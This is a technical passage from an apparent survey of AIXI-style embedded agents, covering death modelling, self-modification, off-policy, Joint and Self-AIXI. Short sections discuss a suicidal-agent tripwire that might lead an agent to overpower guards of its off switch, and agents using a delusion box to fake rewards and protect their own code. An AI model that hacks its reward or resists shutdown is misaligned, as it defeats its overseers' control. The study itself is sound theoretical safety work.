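$$L_\nu(ha) \;=\; 1-\sum_{e}\nu(e \mid ha)$$

where the sum includes every possible next percept $e$. Martin and colleagues define death as the event that no percept follows the action, so $L_\nu(ha)$ is the probability of dying at this step. The agent takes no further actions either, because a policy needs a new percept before it can give the next action. This definition can express any pattern of risk. If the chance of death should be 1 per cent on even steps and 5 per cent on odd ones, infinitely many semimeasures have exactly those shortfalls.

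Death can also be a state that the agent enters and never leaves, in which it receives the same percept at every step whatever it does. Martin and colleagues show how to convert an environment with missing probability into one with such a state. They add a death percept with reward 0, give it all the missing probability, and make it repeat forever once it appears. The probabilities then add up to 1, and every policy has the same value as before.

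The proof is short. A policy's value is a sum of rewards, each multiplied by the probability of receiving it, and the conversion adds only terms in which the reward is 0. Suppose an environment pays 1 at each of three steps but has a 10 per cent chance of ending before each payment. The value is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 2.439. With a death state, the agent also has a 10 per cent chance of receiving 0 at the first step, 19 per cent at the second and 27.1 per cent at the third, which leaves the total at 2.439. (This is the recursive value. The iterative value, which throws away histories that end, would give a different result.)

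This supports Wyeth's point that AIXI needs no special symbol for death.

### Subtracting 1 from every reward

Death has value 0 because a history that has ended adds nothing more to the sum. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no future is worse than death, but if they lie between −1 and 0, no future is better than death.

Suppose an agent knows its environment and is standing at the edge of a cliff with ten steps left. Staying on the path earns a reward of 0.6 per step, and jumping means certain death. The table shows how the totals change when the designer subtracts 1 from every reward.

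| Choice | Rewards from 0 to 1 | Rewards from −1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on the path | 6 | −4 |
| Jump, with death as missing probability | 0 | 0 |
| Jump, with a death state that pays the lowest reward | 0 | −10 |

In an environment that never ends, subtracting 1 from every reward would lower every policy's ten-step total by 10, and the best policy would stay the same. Here it lowers the value of staying by 10 and leaves the value of jumping at 0, so the agent jumps. Subtracting any number greater than 0.6, the reward for staying, has the same effect. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change the agent's choice, since zero remains zero.

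Martin and colleagues proved two general results for an agent that knows its environment. If no reward is negative, the agent never takes an action that leads to certain and immediate death, as long as another action has a value above 0. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. An agent with positive rewards would still risk death for a large enough gain, such as by giving up a safe total reward of 6 for a 70 per cent chance of 10.

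The shift would also change the scrap-sorting robot's decision about the anvil. With 100 steps left, leaving the anvil alone is now worth −50. Dropping it is worth −10 if percepts continue and 0 if they stop, so the robot drops the anvil whatever probability it gives to survival. But some of AIXI's hypotheses predict blank percepts with the lowest possible reward after the impact. Under those hypotheses, a fatal drop is worth −100, and the robot again drops the anvil only if it gives survival a probability above 5/9. With rewards from 0 to 1, it didn't matter whether percepts stopped or went blank. After the shift, these two kinds of hypothesis can lead to opposite actions, even if they agree about everything the robot has seen so far.

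Martin and colleagues suggest using this effect as a tripwire, a mechanism that shuts an AI down before it becomes dangerous. Existing proposals need a precise condition for the shutdown, and a very capable system might find a way around it. An agent with negative rewards would need no such condition, because it would destroy itself as soon as it was competent enough to do so. Martin and colleagues call the proposal tentative and acknowledge that a suicidal agent is itself a hazard, and that giving it a safe way to destroy itself is hard. Another difficulty is that the agent will press the off switch before doing any useful work if the switch is easy to reach, but will have a reason to overpower people if they guard it.

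### Why survival makes AIXI more confident

AIXI does not know its environment, so it must estimate its risk of death from experience. Suppose the true environment $\mu$ carries a 1 per cent risk of death at every step. AIXI's mixture also contains a safe version, $\mu_{\text{norm}}$, which rescales the probabilities of the next percept to add up to 1. If only one percept is possible at each step, $\mu$ gives it probability 0.99 and $\mu_{\text{norm}}$ gives it probability 1. Each step the agent survives therefore multiplies the odds of $\mu$ against $\mu_{\text{norm}}$ by 0.99.

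If the safe version takes ten more bits to describe, the odds start at about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the risky one. Leaving out all other hypotheses, they change as follows:

| Steps survived | Odds, risky to safe | Estimated risk at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 to 1 | 1.00% |
| 100 | 366 to 1 | 1.00% |
| 500 | 6.6 to 1 | 0.87% |
| 688 | about even | 0.50% |
| 1,000 | 1 to 23 | 0.04% |

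Martin and colleagues proved that in any risky environment these odds can only fall or stay the same. Only the agent's death could raise them, and the agent cannot learn from that. They also proved that AIXI's estimate of its risk tends to zero along the history it experiences.

If the risk of death is a constant 1 per cent at each step, the agent is certain to die eventually, so it has no infinite history along which its estimate of the risk could converge. The limit still holds for a hypothetical agent that happens to survive every step, because the proof replaces $\mu$ with $\mu_{\text{norm}}$. For that agent, the estimate goes to zero while the true risk stays at 1 per cent.

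This is a reasonable way to learn from evidence. Imagine a million robots in risky worlds and a thousand in safe ones, which matches the starting odds. After 1,000 steps, about 43 of the million are still running, along with the entire thousand. A surviving robot is right to consider itself 96 per cent likely to be in a safe world, because 96 per cent of the survivors are in safe worlds.

The other 43 survivors are badly wrong, however, and may act on their mistake. Suppose one of them comes to a bridge that collapses 1 per cent of the time. The rest of its life is worth 50, and it would lose 0.1 by taking a safe detour. Crossing loses it 0.5 on average, but the robot estimates the loss at about 0.02 and crosses.

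This kind of error is dangerous because experience cannot correct it. A forecaster who underestimates the chance of rain can adjust after it rains. But an agent whose prior gives too much weight to safe worlds will only grow more confident in them for as long as it lives, even though it updates correctly.

Watching other machines helps only for a time. If one robot in a hundred falls silent at each step, a rule that covers every robot, including the observer, will probably start with more weight than one that exempts the observer. But each step the observer survives is evidence for the exemption. After 10,000 steps, this evidence amounts to about 145 bits, enough to outweigh the added complexity of even a very complicated exemption.

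AIXI's growing confidence that it will survive applies only to the actions it takes. Martin and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can stay on a safe path or jump off a cliff. AIXI may become certain that it will live forever on the path and still believe that it would die if it jumped. A long and safe life gives the scrap-sorting robot no reason to drop the anvil, but surviving many smaller blows to its chip might.

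### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter question whether the missing probability is related to death. A program can stop producing output because its calculation never finishes, whatever happens to the agent's hardware, and they know of no strong argument that programs tend to stop producing output when the agent would die. They propose that such a program has failed to make a prediction, and that the missing probability represents ignorance about what comes next.

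Suppose a semimeasure gives probability 1/2 to a next bit of 0 and 1/4 to a next bit of 1. On this reading, the true probability of a 0 could be anything from 1/2 to 3/4, depending on how the missing quarter is split between the two bits. The agent therefore has a set of possible distributions, called a credal set. Wyeth and Hutter give each policy a single value using the Choquet integral, which generalises the ordinary average. For these semimeasures, it equals the policy's worst-case expected reward over the distributions in the set.

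If the possible rewards include 0 and none are negative, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever. This has the same value as death, so both readings lead to the same behaviour. The readings differ when every possible reward is positive, as in an environment that Wyeth and Hutter call perilous. In this environment, action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, the environment has a 1/2 chance of ending before giving the reward. The reward at step $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$.

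An agent that always takes action 1 gets a value of 1. If it always takes action 2, the reward at step $t$ arrives with probability $2^{-t}$, and under the death reading the value is

$$2\left(\tfrac14+\tfrac1{16}+\tfrac1{64}+\cdots\right)=\tfrac23.$$

Under the ignorance reading, the missing probability belongs to histories that continue. Rewards in those histories can only be 1 or 2, so the worst case is a reward of 1 at every step. This adds another 2/3, for a total of 4/3.

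If the agent normalises its probabilities instead, the danger disappears, and always taking action 2 is worth 2.

| Treatment of the missing probability | Always action 1 | Always action 2 | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 | 2/3 | Action 1 |
| Ignorance, assuming the worst | 1 | 4/3 | Action 2 |
| Normalised | 1 | 2 | Action 2 |

Assuming the worst also removes the effect of shifting the rewards. If the rewards lie between −1 and 0, the worst continuation after the jump from the cliff is −1 at every remaining step. Jumping is then worth −10, the same as with a death state that gives the lowest reward, and the agent stays on the path. So AIXI's mixture makes an agent with negative rewards suicidal only if the agent also treats the missing probability as an ending worth 0.

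However, ignorance alone is not a reason to assume the worst, as Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge. They suggest looking for a well-justified way to normalise instead, but the choice of method would matter a great deal in the anvil example. Suppose the robot gives only 10 per cent of its weight to hypotheses in which its percepts continue after the impact, and 90 per cent to hypotheses in which they stop. Ordinary normalisation would ignore that 90 per cent once the anvil had fallen. With the original rewards, dropping the anvil would then be worth 90 and leaving it alone 50, so the robot would drop it.

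Wyeth and Hutter also offer a more direct solution for designers who interpret missing probability as death. Their general version of AIXI replaces the sum of rewards with a utility function, which can assign a value to every history, including those that end. A designer could then choose the value of death deliberately, for example by giving a high value to a history in which a rescue robot saves someone and is then destroyed, and a low value to one in which it is destroyed without saving anyone.

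### Damage that leaves the agent running

Interpreting missing probability as death answers part of Bensinger's charge of immortalism in *The Problem with AIXI*, because it shows that AIXI can represent an end to its percepts. It does not show that hypotheses with such an end get enough weight. It also does not cover an anvil that only dents the chip, after which the robot might keep receiving percepts and moving its arm under the control of an altered program. No probability would go missing in that case, because percepts would keep arriving.

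Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring studied this kind of damage in *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (2011). They considered agents similar to AIXI that can change their own code, in environments that can read the code but not write to it. They used a thought experiment called the Simpleton Gambit to examine whether such agents would harm themselves. The agent can get a higher reward than it could in any other way, but only by making itself unable to do anything except a default action, according to the entry *Simpleton Gambit* on the online forum LessWrong.

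An agent that maximises reward accepts if it is sure that the offer is genuine. If it currently receives a reward of 0.5 a step and would receive 1 a step under the gambit, then over the next 100 steps accepting yields 100 and refusing yields 50. If a false offer would leave it with nothing, it should accept only if the probability that the offer is genuine exceeds 1/2. Whether or not the offer is genuine, an agent that accepts loses all control over its future. Its percepts continue, however, so it does not die in the sense that interprets missing probability as death.

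In a companion paper, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, also let the environment rewrite the agent's code. At each step the environment returns an observation that includes $c$, the program that will choose the next action. The original program assigns action $a$ after history $h$ the value

$$v(h,a)=\sum_{o}\rho(o\mid ha)\,\bigl[\,w\,u(h')+v(h',c(h'))\,\bigr]$$

where $\rho$ is its belief about the next observation $o$, and $h'$ is the history extended by $a$ and $o$. The utility $u(h')$ takes the place of the reward, and $w$ is its weight. The important term is $c(h')$, the action that the new program would choose. AIXI's formula has a maximum in its place.

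The difference matters for the agent that damages its processor if it presses the red button. A planner that assumed a fixed policy preferred red to green. Under Ring and Orseau's formula, red is worth 2 and green 4, so an agent that knows about the damage presses green.

AIXI could get the same totals from a hypothesis in which the lever is the cause. But after the damage, the altered program is no longer AIXI, so AIXI's learning guarantees do not apply to what the agent does next.

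Ring and Orseau call an agent mortal if its code can change so that it no longer pursues its original utility. They define a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 at each step if its code is still the original and 0 otherwise. They compare it with a reward-maximising agent that has access to a delusion box, a device that lets an agent replace its observations. Since rewards are part of the observations, the agent can use the box to give itself a reward of 1 at every step. They argue that it will do so by the time it assigns the box's existence a probability above $1/(2-\bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the average reward it expects without the box. If $\bar r$ is 0.5, the threshold is 2/3.

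Once the agent has secured its reward, it can lose it only if something changes the code that operates the box. Ring and Orseau consider a simple case in which the only possible replacement is a program that always sets the reward to 0. The best reward-maximising agent then behaves exactly like the best survival agent. The comparison assumes agents that already know their environment, and Ring and Orseau only expect that learning agents would come to behave similarly. They also argue for most of their claims informally.

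The result depends on what the replacement program does, much as the cliff example depended on the value of death. If the replacement left the reward at 1, the agent would have no reason to protect its code.

Some agents in their comparison do not become survival agents. An agent that seeks knowledge cannot learn about the world from observations it has written itself, so it has no lasting use for the delusion box. It still protects its code, because an altered program would stop looking for information, but keeping the code intact isn't enough to satisfy it. An agent that seeks correct predictions can use the box to get perfectly predictable observations, but those observations hide any approaching threat to its code.

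Unlike death in Martin and colleagues' model, a change of code can be temporary, so an agent may learn from it. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the survival agent's program for one step whenever it takes action 0, then restores it. Once the agent considers this environment probable enough, it never takes action 0 again, so it will not find out if the action later becomes harmless. This agent may become too cautious after losing its program once, whereas an agent that can only die permanently grows more confident with each risk it survives.

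Ring and Orseau's model keeps part of the Cartesian boundary. The environment stores the agent's code and can change it, but an infinitely fast device outside the environment runs the code. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) removes this device and has the environment perform all of the agent's computations. In its most extreme version, the agent is just bits on the tape of the machine that computes the world. According to Wyeth and Hutter, this seems to capture all the problems of embedded agents, but it assumes too little to be a clearly useful theory of intelligence.

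## Agents that treat their own actions as evidence

People know that thinking depends on the brain partly because injuries, drugs and electrodes change what people do. AIXI cannot reach the same conclusion about itself, because none of its hypotheses predicts its actions. If AIXI chooses to move a robot arm right and a fault moves the arm left, the history records a move to the left. An agent that tried to explain its own actions might find that physics partly explains them, and infer that an anvil could stop it from acting at all.

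Three variants of AIXI build on the idea of treating an agent's own actions as evidence. Off-policy AIXI works out what it would have chosen and can compare that with what happened. Joint AIXI uses the same hypotheses to predict both actions and percepts. Self-AIXI learns to predict its own policy.

### Recomputing its own choices

Cole Wyeth uses "action corruption" to mean interference that makes the action carried out differ from the one the policy chose. AIXI's basic definition doesn't specify what it should do afterwards, because AIXI would never have produced such a history on its own. The usual extension takes the recorded actions as given and chooses the best action from there. Wyeth compares this to taking over the controller after watching a clumsy friend play a video game. The friend's mistakes aren't evidence about the rules of the game.

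Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for pushing a lever left and 0 for pushing it right. Whenever a lamp is lit, engineers reverse the signal to the robot's arm.

| Lamp | Chosen | Carried out | Reward | Usual AIXI's record | Off-policy AIXI's record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | Left | Left | 1 | Left paid 1 | Left paid 1 |
| Lit | Left | Right | 0 | Right paid 0 | Left paid 0 |

The usual AIXI's record fits a simple theory in which choosing left always brings a reward and choosing right never does. The robot therefore chooses left again the next time the lamp is lit, gets no reward, and may repeat this forever.

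Off-policy AIXI ignores the recorded actions. It needs a version of AIXI's policy $\pi$ that breaks ties by a fixed rule, so that the percepts $e_1, e_2, \ldots$ determine what it would have chosen at each step:

$$a^*_t := \pi(a^*_1 e_1 \ldots a^*_{t-1} e_{t-1})$$

It then acts as AIXI would after a history of these recomputed actions and the percepts it actually received. In the example, it learns that choosing left under the lamp yields no reward, then tries right and receives a reward of 1 because the reversed signal moves the arm left. The ε-optimal version is still limit computable when it recomputes the past, although at step $t$ the approximation takes roughly $t$ times as long to settle.

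Wyeth proved a theorem about this agent. Let $f$ be a rule that gives the probability of each action being carried out, depending on the action chosen and on what has happened so far. Let $\mu$ be the environment, and let $\mu_f$ be a larger environment that receives the chosen action, corrupts it according to $f$ and passes the result to $\mu$. Then off-policy AIXI, with its actions corrupted by $f$, receives every sequence of percepts in $\mu$ with the same probability as ordinary AIXI does in $\mu_f$. The expected rewards are therefore equal too:

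$$V_{\mu}^{\,f\circ\pi_{\text{off}}} \;=\; V_{\mu_f}^{\,\pi}$$

The proof is short. Since off-policy AIXI's choices depend only on the percepts, both agents make the same choices after the same percepts, and those choices go through the same corruption into the same environment. If $f$ and $\mu$ are computable, then $\mu_f$ is one of AIXI's hypotheses, and AIXI's learning guarantees apply, with the lamp's effect treated as part of the environment.

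The theorem holds for any deterministic policy, including a terrible one, so it doesn't show that either agent does well. AIXI can make fatal mistakes in $\mu_f$, as it can elsewhere. The theorem also assumes that interference affects an action only after the agent has chosen it, so it doesn't cover damage to the stored percepts or to the calculation that recomputes past choices.

### From harmless tampering to the anvil

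Wyeth's argument about the anvil goes beyond the theorem. Before giving the robot powerful tools, engineers show it much of the world and tamper with its chip in harmless ways. The robot can see its arm, so its percepts show what it did, while the recomputation gives what it chose. Tampering makes the two differ, and the difference follows the same physical laws as everything else the robot has observed. Hypotheses that explain the difference by those laws therefore gain weight.

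Suppose the robot can explain each kind of tampering with a separate 8-bit exception, or all of them with one 40-bit rule that connects the arm to the currents in the chip. After two kinds of tampering, the exceptions take 16 bits and are the simpler explanation. After ten, they take 80 bits, and the single rule is 40 bits shorter, which makes it about a trillion times more probable. That rule also predicts that a crushed chip will never again move the arm as the robot chooses. This gives the robot a reason to avoid the anvil, even though it still cannot represent its choices as the product of the chip.

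A rule that made an exception for complete destruction would fit the same tests, so the argument depends on the exception taking extra bits to encode. Wyeth relies on the informal principle that AIXI gives reasonable weight to any theory people can easily describe and will eventually act on that theory if it predicts well. Dogmatic priors show that this principle fails for some universal machines.

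The robot might also conclude from physics that its choices never have any effect, because the currents in its chip determine the arm's movements whether or not anyone tampers with those currents. Wyeth expects it to avoid this conclusion, because it knows its recomputed choices exactly, while no hypothesis can compute them from physics. If a physical theory gives each movement a probability of 0.9, and the theory that the robot's choices determine the movements gives each a probability of 1, then after 200 movements the evidence favors the second theory by more than a billion to one. A computable approximation of AIXI could lose this advantage, since a long enough simulation of the chip might predict every movement. But, as in the example of the computer that controls a robot arm, a theory in which choices have no effect would not change which action looks best.

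A physical robot could only approximate AIXI's choices, and more computing power would improve the approximation. With a faster processor, the agent that gets half of its multiplication problems right might recompute an old problem, find that it should have answered 56 instead of 54, and treat the old answer as a corrupted action. It could then infer that faster processors reduce corruption, which would give it a reason to improve itself that AIXI's formula doesn't provide. Wyeth thinks this may happen under some approximation methods but could not prove it, because the approximations may not converge in a stable way.

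Wyeth also accepts that off-policy AIXI learns about its hardware only when something interferes with it, and perhaps cannot infer from the mere existence of computers that it might be one. Before it learns this, it could injure itself. He agrees that it would be wise to include a signal like pain, and that without one engineers would have to protect the robot until it had learned enough.

### What an action reveals about the world

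Wyeth notes that people may remember only what they saw and felt themselves do, not their choices. This suggests a more radical design, in which the agent keeps no separate record of its choices and predicts its visible actions along with everything else. Wyeth and Hutter studied such an agent, Joint AIXI, which applies the universal distribution $\xi_U$ to the whole sequence of actions and percepts $a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 \ldots$, as though one program had printed all of it. They describe this as the most obvious way to make AIXI an embedded agent, but say that researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that it would fail.

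After a history $h$ and an action $a_t$, Joint AIXI predicts the next percept by

$$\xi_U(e_t \mid h a_t) = \sum_i w_i(h a_t)\,\nu_i(e_t \mid h a_t), \qquad w_i(h a_t) = \frac{w_i\,\nu_i(h a_t)}{\xi_U(h a_t)}$$

where $w_i$ is the initial weight of hypothesis $\nu_i$. Unlike in AIXI's mixture, a hypothesis here also gains weight by predicting actions. Of the two earlier theories that differ only in whether they predict 20 of the agent's choices, Joint AIXI therefore favours the one that does.

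The formula treats the action under consideration as evidence in the same way, so Joint AIXI follows a version of evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. AIXI instead treats its actions as inputs from outside the world, and so follows causal decision theory, which recommends the action with the best effects.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* illustrates the difference with two identical copies of an AI that play the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. AIXI defects, because defecting gains it 1 whatever the twin does. Now suppose a joint predictor gives 80 per cent of its weight to the hypothesis that both copies always choose alike, and 20 per cent to the hypothesis that the twin chooses at random. It expects the twin to cooperate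 with probability 0.9 if it cooperates itself, and 0.1 if it defects. Cooperating is therefore worth 1.8 and defecting 1.2, so it cooperates.

A preference for short programs naturally leads to such beliefs, because a world with two copies of one agent has a shorter description than a world with two unrelated agents. The same paper proves that a universal prior over whole worlds always makes an agent's policy informative about its environment.

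An agent that treats its own action as evidence can also misjudge what the action will achieve. Suppose a robot's chip is equally likely to be hot or cool. A hot chip chooses left 90 per cent of the time and leaves the robot with a reward of 0.2, while a cool chip chooses left 10 per cent of the time and leaves it with 0.8. Going left adds 0.1 in either case. AIXI expects 0.6 from left and 0.5 from right, so it goes left. A joint predictor expects 0.36 from left and 0.74 from right, because choosing left would suggest that the chip is hot. It therefore goes right and gives up the extra 0.1, although going right does not cool the chip.

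Wyeth and Hutter also describe a mixture that lies between the two. It includes the same joint hypotheses but changes their weights only according to how well they predict percepts. If being hot and being cool are separate hypotheses, a single choice no longer shifts weight between them, and the robot goes left. The agent's actions still count as evidence within any one hypothesis, such as one in which the chip is hot half the time. This mixture dominates both AIXI's and Joint AIXI's. However, it may sacrifice computability, because turning a joint hypothesis into an environment means dividing one probability by another, and a program cannot always approximate the result from below.

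Joint AIXI also keeps AIXI's assumption that it will choose the best action at every later step. In the earlier example, pressing a red button damages the agent's processor, and the agent then always pulls a lever the wrong way. Joint AIXI may predict these wrong pulls, but it still calculates the value of pressing the button as if it will make the best pull each time. That value therefore includes rewards the agent will never collect.

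### An environment that copies each action

Wyeth and Hutter used a very simple environment to test whether Joint AIXI's predictor can learn. The agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives the same number as its reward. A history might begin 11 00 11 11 00, where the first bit of each pair is the action and the second is the reward.

$M$'s usual guarantee covers this history if the actions come from a computable process, which can be random. But Joint AIXI's actions may be harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so Wyeth and Hutter considered the worst possible sequence of actions. They found that for some sequences the predictor never settles on the copying rule.

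The result comes from work on classification by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*. Hutter had asked whether $M$ can always learn a simple rule for the labels even if no program generates the data, and the question had been open for six years. Lattimore and colleagues proved that when every second bit repeats the one before, which a person would soon notice, $M$ can fail to become certain of the pattern.

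Their proof first builds a string $z$ after which $M$ expects almost nothing to follow:

1. Choose a number $n$ and start with an empty string.
2. Approximate $M$ from below until the estimate for $z0$ or $z1$ exceeds $2^{-n}$.
3. Add the other bit to $z$ and return to step 2.

Each added bit leaves at least $2^{-n}$ of the probability on the branch not taken, so the string stops growing after at most $2^n$ bits. At that point $z0$ and $z1$ each have probability at most $2^{-n}$. But $z$ is fairly probable, because a short program containing little more than $n$ can print it by following these steps. For $n = 100$, ignoring constants, $z$ has a probability of at least 1 in 10,000, while its two continuations together have at most $2^{-99}$. So $M$ gives odds of more than $10^{25}$ to 1 that nothing will follow. The program that prints $z$ does print nothing more, because it keeps waiting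 for an estimate that never rises far enough.

Lattimore and colleagues joined such strings into an infinite sequence on which $M$ infinitely often gives a probability close to 1 that the output has ended. They then wrote every bit twice, so that the sequence follows the copying rule. Any program that stops after a given bit of the original sequence has a counterpart, a constant number of bits longer, that stops after the first copy of that bit. Programs that stop before the second copy therefore hold at least a fixed share of the weight at infinitely many points, which keeps the probability of the correct bit at least a fixed amount below 1 at those points.

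On the copied bits, $M$'s probability for the correct bit never falls below some fixed positive number, and its probability for the wrong bit shrinks towards zero, so always guessing the likelier bit would eventually produce no mistakes. $M$ assigns the remaining probability to neither bit. If Joint AIXI interprets this missing probability as the chance that it dies before its next reward, it underestimates that reward.

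These failures compound over a history. If the predictor gives the correct percept a probability of 0.9 at each of a hundred steps, its probability for the whole run is below 0.00003, and over an infinite history of this kind it falls to zero. AIXI's mixture always gives these percepts at least the weight it gives the copying environment, so Joint AIXI's mixture doesn't dominate AIXI's. Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that AIXI's doesn't dominate Joint AIXI's either.

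The result doesn't show that Joint AIXI would fail in the copying environment, because the agent may never choose one of the harmful sequences. An agent that maximizes reward has good reason to choose 1. If it eventually does so at every step, its history is a finite sequence followed only by 1s. A program can print such a history, so $M$'s ordinary guarantee ensures that the agent learns to predict the reward. Nobody has proved that Joint AIXI eventually always chooses 1, and Wyeth and Hutter say they don't know whether it learns to behave well in reasonable environments.

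### What normalisation repairs

Rescaling $M$'s predictions so that they sum to 1 removes the problem. Lattimore and colleagues proved that the normalised predictor learns every computable rule that correctly predicts some of the bits, whatever the other bits are. At every point in the actual sequence, the rule must either predict the next bit or report that it makes no prediction, but on other strings it may run forever without answering. Where the rule makes a prediction, the normalised predictor's probability for the correct bit tends to 1 as the sequence continues. This result surprised them because apparently no earlier result about prediction had depended on normalisation.

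The proof concerns programs that break the rule at a given step. Because the rule is computable, a machine can detect a program's first mistake and cut off its output there. This gives a program that prints a finite string and halts, so it has to specify where the string ends. Steffen Lempp and colleagues had shown that, along any infinite sequence, programs that print exactly the bits so far and halt hold a vanishing fraction of $M$'s total weight. Changing the last bit takes only a constant number of extra program bits, so the wrong continuations become negligible too.

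Wyeth and Hutter applied this to agents. In any computable, deterministic environment that never ends, including the copying environment, the normalised version of Joint AIXI's predictor learns to predict the percepts whatever actions the agent takes. Normalisation doesn't make the predictions harder to compute, since they are limit computable in both versions. But it can remove warnings of danger along with the missing probability, as it does in the perilous environment.

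The theorem gives no bound on how long learning takes. Lattimore and colleagues hoped that the total error might stay below a constant multiple of the rule's complexity. Bauwens and Kuznetsov later found that label errors can add up past any limit, which appears to rule this out.

Random environments are a harder problem. If the environment copies each action with only 90 per cent probability, nobody knows whether the normalised predictor must learn that probability for every sequence of actions. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the theorem extends to such cases.

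*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) proves the corresponding result for a different predictor, whose hypotheses can consult the predictor's own forecasts. The proof uses a hypothesis that follows the rule wherever the rule applies and copies the predictor's forecasts everywhere else. Since this hypothesis belongs to the predictor's own class, dominance limits how much better it can do than the predictor. For a rule of 100 bits, the squared errors in the predicted probabilities add up to at most about 35 on average, plus a constant. The proof doesn't carry over to $M$, because $M$'s forecasts are too hard for its own hypotheses to compute. Kusum notes that the question remains open for the ordinary predictor.

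### An agent that predicts its own policy

After every percept, AIXI discards its earlier work and searches all possible futures again. Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero and MuZero save some of this effort by training a network to predict the moves that their search finds. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues extended this idea in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), which introduced Self-AIXI.

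Self-AIXI has AIXI's mixture ξ over environments and a second mixture, ζ, over policies it might be following. A policy gains weight whenever it predicts the agent's own action well. At each step the agent chooses

$$\pi_S(h) := \arg\max_a\, Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h, a)$$

where $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$ is the expected reward if the agent takes action $a$ now and afterwards behaves as ζ predicts. AIXI's formula assumes the best possible action at every later step, while Self-AIXI looks for an improvement only at the present one. Its self-prediction then learns from the improved action, and later improvements build on it.

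Suppose an agent knows the rules of a game played in rounds. Door A gives a reward of 0.4 and ends the round. Door B leads to a second room, where going left gives 0 and going right gives 1. At first the agent expects to go left or right with equal probability, so it values door B at about 0.5 and chooses it over door A. In the second room, it compares left and right directly and goes right. If it updates its prediction of its own choice by Laplace's rule, it values door B at 2/3 in the next round, 3/4 in the one after, and eventually close to 1.

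If door A now gives a reward of 0.6, the agent takes it every time and never sees what it would do in the second room. Its estimate for door B stays at 0.5, so it keeps getting 0.6 a round, although it would have gone right and received 1 if it had ever opened door B.

Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's value approaches AIXI's in expectation, but their proof relies on an assumption that excludes such cases. Roughly, the agent's predicted behaviour must not be much further from optimal after actions it avoids than after actions it takes. They conjecture that Self-AIXI meets such a condition except in some exotic classes of environments. The game with the 0.6 door casts doubt on this because its rules are simple and the agent knows them. The problem comes entirely from the agent's beliefs about itself.

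The proof also assumes that Self-AIXI's own policy is among the policies it considers. Adding that policy to an existing class isn't enough, because this changes ζ, which may change the policy. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) points out that Catt and colleagues constructed no policy class with this property, and supplies one using reflective oracles. Under an additional assumption, if some policy can learn to act optimally in every environment of a class, Self-AIXI does so too. Catt and colleagues had not yet found interesting classes that meet all the conditions for this result.

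Self-AIXI's beliefs about its policy and about the world are independent, so seeing itself cooperate gives it no evidence about what its twin will do. It can still account for its own defects when it plans, such as the processor damage caused by pressing the red button. If Self-AIXI assigns probability $s$ to always pulling the lever the wrong way after red, it values red at $2 + 3(1-s)$ and green at 4, so it presses green when $s$ is above 1/3. The planning formulas of AIXI and Joint AIXI don't include this possibility. However, the convergence theorem doesn't cover such damage, because it assumes that Self-AIXI's own rule chooses every action. The agent would also need some way to learn $s$ before doing permanent harm, for example from damage that wears off.

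Catt and colleagues tested whether self-prediction helps by modifying MC-AIXI-CTW, the agent based on context trees. Both versions searched ahead with 500 simulations per action. The original simulated random actions beyond the part of the future that the search had explored, while the new version used a second set of context trees to predict its own actions there. Each agent played each game once for 10,000 steps, and the table gives its average reward over the last 2,000.

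| Game | Random simulated actions | Self-predicted actions |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | −1.0 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.5 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.0 | 0.24 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Kuhn poker | 1.98 | 1.93 |

The poker rewards are evidently on a different scale from those in the earlier experiments. Self-prediction helped a great deal in the first three games, but Catt and colleagues found no significant difference in the other two. Each game was run only once, so small differences mean little. The new version reached the best possible average of 0.24 in the grid, but its 0.5 in the tiger game is less than half the best long-run average of 1.08. The original agent had come close to the best results in these games, given more training and, in most of them, more simulations.

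The experiment shows that a self-model can make planning more efficient, but it doesn't test the agent in the theorem, which looks only one step ahead. Both versions also took random actions, at a rate that started at 20 per cent and fell by a thousandth of its value at each step, so each run had about 200 of them. In the game with two doors, random actions would sometimes lead the agent through door B and show it that it goes right, but the theoretical agent doesn't have this help.

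## Hypotheses about a world that contains the agent

The convergence theorem for Self-AIXI assumes that the agent's own policy is among the policies it considers. AIXI's guarantees likewise require the true environment to have positive weight in its mixture, so they don't cover an environment that contains a second AIXI.

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied the same difficulty in 1993, for players who learn about each other during a repeated game. They proved that such players eventually come close to an equilibrium if each assigns a positive probability, a "grain of truth", to the strategies the others use. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best responses of players who expect their opponents' strategies to come from this set.

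Kalai and Lehrer solved a small case, the repeated prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs from the earlier game between twins, mutual cooperation earns each player 2 in a round and a lone defector gets 3. Every strategy in their set cooperates up to some round and then defects forever, or defects forever as soon as the opponent does. A player who is sure that the opponent will cooperate up to round 10 should cooperate only up to round 9. Defecting in round 10 earns 3 instead of 2 and makes no difference afterwards, because the opponent will defect from then on anyway. This best response is also in the set, so the set has the required property. But the set works for only one game, and its players are very simple.

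Larger sets are much harder to find. The set of all computable strategies fails because the best response to a mixture of them is generally uncomputable, for the same reason that AIXI is. Adding that response gives the other players a new strategy to consider, which changes their best responses. The set of all strategies contains every best response, but it is uncountable, so no prior can give each member a positive probability. Players can't simulate each other either, because player 1 would simulate player 2 simulating player 1, and so on, and neither would ever choose an action.

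### Questions about machines that ask questions

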